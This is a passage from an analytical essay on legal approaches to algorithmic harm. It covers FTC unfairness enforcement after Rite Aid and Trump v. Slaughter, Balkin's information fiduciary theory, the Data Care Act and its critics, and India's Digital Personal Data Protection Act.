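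Slaughter's taxonomy includes both faulty inputs and a failure to test. The deletion order went further than the one in Everalbum, because the main complaint was about how Rite Aid had used the images, not how it had obtained them. No order comes closer to putting the white paper into practice, and Slaughter was one of the three commissioners who approved it. But Reuters had exposed the cameras in July 2020, a year before the white paper, and FTC staff had been urging companies to test their algorithms for bias since at least April 2021. The agency could easily have brought the same case without Yale. Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, before most of the ban had run.

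### The dispute over unfairness

Critics of Slaughter's reading object that when Congress wants to ban discrimination, it says so explicitly. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, names the groups it protects and the business it covers. Much of that detail would have been unnecessary, they argue, if "unfair" already included discrimination in every market. A federal judge in Texas accepted a version of this argument in *Chamber of Commerce v. CFPB* (2023). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, had tried to police discrimination under a definition of unfairness almost identical to the FTC's. The judge held that Congress would have needed to grant such a broad power clearly.

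Slaughter answers that Congress wrote Section 5 in general terms and that the FTC has applied it to new practices for more than a century. The test requires a substantial injury to consumers, and nothing in it excludes injuries to people who share a race. Laws also often overlap. This reading of Section 5 seems fair, though the Texas decision suggests that some courts would reject it.

Weighing benefits is a more practical problem. Suppose a lender adopts a model that predicts defaults more accurately, lowers interest rates for most customers and rejects more Black applicants. Under civil rights law, the lender may have to show that it had no less discriminatory way of reaching the same goal. Under the unfairness test, the savings to other customers could count in the lender's favour. Slaughter conceded that having to weigh benefits was a hurdle but thought the unfairness power still worth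 using. In Rite Aid, the FTC largely avoided the problem by attacking the careless use of a bad system and treating the racial disparity as part of the harm. Because the company settled, no court ruled on the theory.

### Trump v. Slaughter and after

In March 2025 President Trump fired Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the FTC's two remaining Democrats. By law, a president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. According to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Trump alleged none of these and told the two commissioners that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, but the Supreme Court put that ruling on hold.

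On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the restriction on removing FTC commissioners was unconstitutional, because the FTC exercises executive power and the president must be able to control those who exercise it. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had protected an earlier FTC commissioner. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. A reading of "unfair" that depends on who sits on the commission can therefore be abandoned more quickly than before.

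By then the FTC's priorities had changed. In April 2025 Trump had ordered it and other agencies to review pending cases based on disparate impact, meaning unequal results without proof of intent. In mid-2026, the FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to propose a policy under which AI companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an executive order had required the policy and had singled out Colorado's law on AI discrimination. In the FTC's view, federal law overrides such a law wherever the two conflict.

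Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* contrasts this with the agency's earlier AI work, which was mostly about companies exaggerating what their products could do. The proposed statement also nearly reverses the position of Slaughter, who wanted companies to look for unequal results and correct them. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, the FTC now argued that Colorado's law could make a company suppress a correct answer to avoid an unequal result, and that complying with the law would be no defence to a charge of deception.

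Fairness and accuracy need not conflict. The hospital algorithm, for example, was unfair to Black patients because it predicted illness inaccurately, and correcting the bias made it more accurate. The two aims conflict only when the accurate prediction is also unequal.

The proposal drew criticism from groups that seldom agree. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) objected in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that government should not be the arbiter of truth. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank usually wary of regulation, told the FTC that it knew of no state AI law that made it impossible to obey both the state and the FTC Act. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that Colorado had repealed and replaced the law in question, which had never expressly required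 ideological bias.

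## Fiduciary duties for technology companies in American bills and Indian law

The FTC could drop its reading of "unfair" as soon as its membership changed, but duties written into a statute would be harder to remove. Balkin has argued since 2014 that companies should owe their users the duties of an information fiduciary, which are care, confidentiality and loyalty.

Daniel Solove, another privacy scholar, had suggested borrowing from fiduciary law for this purpose a decade before Balkin, and later complained on the blog TeachPrivacy that critics of the idea had ignored work that predated Balkin's. But legislators took up the idea in the form Balkin gave it.

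### Why a company might be like a doctor

A fiduciary looks after something valuable for another person and must not use it against them. The usual examples involve money, but *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (Balkin, 2014) applied the idea to information. A stranger who learns that someone is ill can generally repeat it, but the patient's doctor cannot, and the patient can sue if the doctor does. American courts do not regard this restriction as a violation of the doctor's First Amendment right to free speech.

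Balkin developed the argument in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). Patients and clients cannot judge or monitor what professionals do, but the professionals encourage their trust anyway. According to Balkin's 2015 summary of the draft, many online services are in a similar position. They keep their operations secret and invite trust, while their users cannot check what will happen to their data. The law could therefore hold these services to similar duties, even if they had promised nothing in their terms of service.

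The comparison with doctors matters because American courts sometimes treat the use of data as speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of prescription records for marketing. An ordinary privacy law could fail in the same way, but Balkin hopes that a fiduciary law would be upheld because it would govern a relationship of trust.

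The duties would vary with the service, so Facebook would owe its users fewer duties than a psychotherapist owes a patient. Size alone would not make a company a fiduciary. Balkin also thought the police should need a warrant to get data from an information fiduciary, since people could reasonably expect it not to betray them.

### The route past the pancake restaurant

Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, wrote in *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy*, a 2016 essay in The Atlantic, that Google Maps, for example, should not send someone driving from an airport to a meeting past an IHOP pancake restaurant just because IHOP had paid it $20. Techdirt's *Would You Be Tempted By This 'Grand Bargain' On Privacy?* quotes the example.

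If the detour added four minutes, the duty of loyalty would forbid it, because Google would be using what it knows about the journey for its own gain at the driver's expense. The driver would probably never find out. Under the duty of confidentiality, Google could not tell IHOP who the driver was or where the meeting was unless IHOP accepted the same duties. Under the duty of care, Google would have to protect the record of the journey from thieves. An advert for pancakes beside a route without the detour would probably be acceptable, since Balkin did not propose to end targeted advertising.

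Balkin extended the argument to algorithms in an October 2016 lecture, *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data*, published as an article in 2017. His laws apply to the people and organisations that use robots, not to the robots themselves, as in Isaac Asimov's fiction. Under his laws, operators of robots, algorithms and AI agents are information fiduciaries for their users, clients and customers. Businesses without that relationship still have duties to the public. Above all, nobody may use superior data and computing power to shift the harms of their activities onto others. Balkin calls this "algorithmic nuisance" and compares it to pollution.

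If Google Maps sent thousands of drivers down a quiet street, for example, Google would owe no loyalty to residents who weren't its users, even though it had shifted noise and danger onto them. A job applicant rejected by an employer's software is in much the same position, because the software company's customer is the employer. Balkin derives transparency, due process and accountability from these duties. His theory therefore covers most of what advocates of algorithmic accountability ask for, but Congress took up only the part about fiduciaries.

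### From a Senate hearing to the Data Care Act

After the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified before two Senate committees on 10 April. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, had read an article by Jack Balkin that week, according to Big Island Video News' *Hawaii Senators Question Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg* (2018). Schatz asked whether Zuckerberg was open to putting the idea of an information fiduciary into law. Zuckerberg called it "certainly an interesting idea" and added that "Jack is very thoughtful in this space".

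Schatz introduced the Data Care Act that December with 14 other Democrats. It would give online companies duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality, and let the FTC write the detailed rules and seek fines. Gizmodo's *Democrats Want Internet Companies to Be Liable for Data Loss* reported that Schatz avoided the word "fiduciary" because it had too many other legal connotations. The bill therefore doesn't use Balkin's phrase, although it draws on his work more than any other American bill does.

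The link is unusually well documented because Senator Schatz named Balkin in public and eight months later introduced a bill with the same three duties. David Pozen, a Columbia law professor who opposed the idea, wrote in *Balkanization on Balkinization* (2019) that the bill "would inscribe Balkin's scholarship in the U.S. Code". Senator Mark Warner was also interested and put information fiduciaries on a list described in *Analyzing Sen. Warner's 20 ideas to regulate the internet giants*. Zittrain reported in Harvard Business Review's *How to Exercise the Power You Didn't Ask For* (2018) that academics were working on such duties with policymakers and companies.

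The Facebook scandal, not Balkin, created much of the demand for a privacy law. California had passed its own law in the meantime, and Schatz told reporters that technology companies needed Congress to act because they feared more state laws.

The bill also differs from Balkin and Zittrain's proposed "grand bargain", in which companies would choose to become fiduciaries and, in return, federal law would override many state privacy laws. The Data Care Act is compulsory and lets state officials sue. According to congress.wiki's *Data Care Act of 2025*, companies cannot use a contract to avoid its requirements.

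### How much loyalty the bill requires

The Data Care Act would bar a company from using people's data to benefit itself at their expense if the use would also cause foreseeable and material physical or financial harm, or would be unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable user.

The detour past IHOP benefits Google but delays the driver by four minutes. That delay is hardly a material harm, and a court might well find the trick annoying but not highly offensive. The bill would therefore probably permit the practice that Balkin and Zittrain used to explain why the duty was needed. Schatz said in 2018 that people expect their data not to be "used against them". The wording for a later version, quoted in Civil Beat's *Schatz Reintroduces Bill to Protect Personal Online Data*, was that data should not be "used to harm them", which describes the bill better.

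The duty of confidentiality is much closer to Balkin's. Companies could generally share data only with others that accepted the same duties, which is what Balkin means when he says the duties must "run with the data".

Schatz reintroduced the bill in 2019, 2021 and 2023. The current version, S. 3570, was introduced on 18 December 2025 and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee the same day. Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3570* lists twelve co-sponsors, of whom ten are Democrats and two are independents who sit with them. In September 2026, Modern Action still listed the referral as the bill's latest step. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, which is very unlikely.

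No Republican sponsored the 2018 or 2025 version of the bill. Andrew Tuch's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2020), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, claims that the fiduciary model has bipartisan support, which fits poorly with this record. Members of both parties may have liked the idea, but that did not lead to votes for this bill.

### Khan and Pozen's objections

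Lina Khan, who was then at Columbia and later chaired the FTC, made the main critique with Pozen in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They agreed with Balkin that large platforms do harm that the law should address, but doubted that fiduciary duties would address it.

Lina Khan and David Pozen argued that Facebook's directors already owe a duty to its shareholders. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books blog, Pozen said that courts in Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, expect directors to put shareholders first wherever the law leaves them a choice. Shareholders can benefit from things that harm users, such as addiction.

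Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that the two duties are fully consistent. This seems legally right. Directors must make money within the law, so they could not betray users for shareholders' benefit if a statute forbade it. Listed fund managers, which have shareholders of their own, already owe duties to their clients. Khan and Pozen's point is stronger where the duty to users is vague, because directors will tend to resolve any doubt in the shareholders' favour. A privacy bill introduced in New York in 2019 would have put the duty to consumers before any duty to shareholders, but it did not pass.

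Advertising is a more serious problem for Balkin. Khan and Pozen point out in *Symposium*, a summary of their essay, that Facebook's paying customers are advertisers, so the company has little reason to put its users first. A doctor needs to know about a patient's illness to treat it, but Facebook can let people message their friends without tracking them across the internet. Informed consent is also doubtful, since surveys suggested that more than two-thirds of users did not know that Facebook classified their interests and traits.

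Balkin acknowledged much of this. In *Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, he wrote that the advertising model encourages companies to "surveil, addict, and manipulate" people. In 2020 he added that fiduciary duties would transform existing business models. But he had also ruled out dismantling targeted advertising, and Zittrain had presented fiduciary duties as a way to avoid heavy-handed regulation. Khan and Pozen have the stronger argument here, because Facebook would consider a duty heavy-handed if it changed how the company makes money, and a duty that didn't would probably change little for users.

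The dispute over free speech is harder to settle. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law that required anti-abortion pregnancy centres to post notices about state services. The Court refused to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with weaker protection. Pozen concluded that Balkin's constitutional advantage was a "fantasy", especially because the older cases concerned close personal relationships and Facebook has billions of users.

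That goes a little too far. The Court still let states regulate professional conduct that involves speech only incidentally, and doctors still have to keep their patients' secrets. A ban on selling a driver's location therefore has a reasonable chance of surviving. A ban on describing the paid route as the "best" one would probably survive too, but only because governments can already prohibit misleading commercial claims, so the fiduciary theory adds little there. Duties that affect what people see online are at more risk. DWT's *Federal Online Safety Legislation Hits Congress* (2026) reports that courts have consistently rejected duty-of-care mandates on services that carry other people's speech. DWT, a law firm, brought many of those cases, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

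In 2020, Balkin proposed another way around the problem. American law protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Balkin regards this immunity as a subsidy and would grant it only to companies that accept fiduciary duties, work with rival services and let regulators inspect their algorithms. These terms are much tougher than those of the 2016 bargain, and the inspections resemble those that Citron and Pasquale had wanted the FTC to conduct. The proposal might still conflict with the First Amendment, because courts also limit the conditions that government can attach to a benefit.

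Finally, Khan and Pozen worried that a mild reform would weaken support for stronger ones, such as breaking up the largest companies. Pozen thought that Zuckerberg's interest in fiduciary duties should make reformers suspicious. Balkin answered that privacy and competition law both need reform, and that more competition alone could make privacy worse, presumably because more companies would compete for the same data. So far there is little sign that the milder reform has weakened support for stronger ones. The FTC sued Facebook for monopolisation in December 2020, while the Data Care Act never left committee.

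### Legislation and a broader duty of loyalty

Courts can recognise new fiduciary relationships without a statute, and Balkin had left open that possibility. Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, argued in *Privacy Legislation, not Common Law Duties* that relying on courts would achieve too little. No court had yet declared a company an information fiduciary. Feld also argued that a duty based on a relationship of trust would cover too few businesses, because cars, thermostats and toys collect data too, and data brokers buy it without dealing with the public. He saw no reason why a judge-made duty would survive a free-speech challenge better than the same duty in a statute.

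Feld valued the theory as a guide for drafting laws. Most privacy laws rely on notice and consent, and some reformers want to treat data as property, which leads to schemes to pay people for it. A fiduciary duty, by contrast, lasts beyond a single transaction, and people sometimes cannot waive it.

The Data Care Act roughly follows Feld's advice. According to the definitions on CongressDocket, it covers any online business that collects identifying data, even incidentally, so a thermostat company could owe the duties whether or not anyone trusted it. A data broker with no users of its own might still not owe them unless it bought the data from a company the Act covers.

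Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University, and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a stronger duty in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022). A company would have to act in the best interests of people who trust it with their data or online experiences, but only to the extent that they had exposed themselves to it. In practice, the duty would mainly ban designing products or processing data in ways that conflict with those interests. It would clearly forbid the detour past IHOP, even without proof of material harm. It would also apply to a misleading button or an endless feed, which may exploit people without misusing their data.

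Legislators adopted the phrase "duty of loyalty" more readily than its substance. The Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act, which Slaughter had backed, contained a duty of loyalty that mostly prohibited deceptive or harmful uses of data. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which a House committee approved in 2022, used the phrase as the title of a part that was largely about collecting less data. Neither bill became law. In *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty*, Richards, Hartzog and Francis objected that some of these proposals required proof of harm and that others were really duties of care. The Data Care Act's threshold is open to the same objection.

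### India's data fiduciaries

India put the word "fiduciary" into law. In 2018 a government committee under B. N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, proposed a data protection law that called the person the "data principal" and the company the "data fiduciary". European law calls them the "data subject" and the "controller". The committee cited Balkin's 2016 article in its report and reasoned that companies should handle data fairly and responsibly because people expect trust and loyalty from those who hold their data.

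The committee began with a duty of loyalty, but its draft bill imposed something closer to a duty of care. The bill required "fair and reasonable" processing that respected the person's privacy, and a company can be fair while still putting its own interests first. Balkin's main legal reason for the theory also mattered less in India, where the constitution expressly permits reasonable restrictions on speech. The committee did not need fiduciary law to defend a privacy statute in court, so the word "fiduciary" served mostly to explain the law's purpose.

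The Indian government introduced a revised bill in 2019 and withdrew it in 2022. Parliament passed a shorter law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, in August 2023. The Act keeps the term "data fiduciary" but drops the general requirement of fair and reasonable processing. It defines a data fiduciary as anyone who decides, alone or with others, why and how to process personal data. This is almost exactly the European definition of a controller, and it covers employers and government departments whether or not people trust them with their data.

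Data fiduciaries must have the person's consent, or another ground that the Act recognises, to process personal data. They must keep data secure, report breaches, correct errors and delete data they no longer need. The penalty for poor security can reach 2.5 billion rupees. The Act also gives the people it protects duties that patients do not owe their doctors, with fines of up to 10,000 rupees for offences such as making a frivolous complaint.

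The Act uses the word "fiduciary" but imposes no general duty of loyalty. If a business paid Google to send an Indian driver on a detour, Google would need a valid ground for using the driver's location, but the Act would not generally require it to choose the best route for the driver.

Parts of the Indian law come closer to a fiduciary duty. Companies may not process children's data in ways likely to harm their well-being, and with some exceptions they may not track children or target advertising at them. The government's rules of November 2025 add duties for "significant" data fiduciaries, which the government selects by criteria such as the amount and sensitivity of the data they process. These companies must carry out an impact assessment and an audit every year, and must check that their algorithmic software is unlikely to endanger people's rights. The rules gave companies eighteen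 months, until May 2027, to prepare for most of the new duties.

The same rules impose a true fiduciary duty on a much smaller group called consent managers. These are registered companies through which people can give, review and withdraw consent. A consent manager must act "in a fiduciary capacity" towards its users and avoid conflicts of interest with the companies that want their data. Google and Facebook, the companies Balkin had in mind, are data fiduciaries under Indian law but owe their users neither duty.
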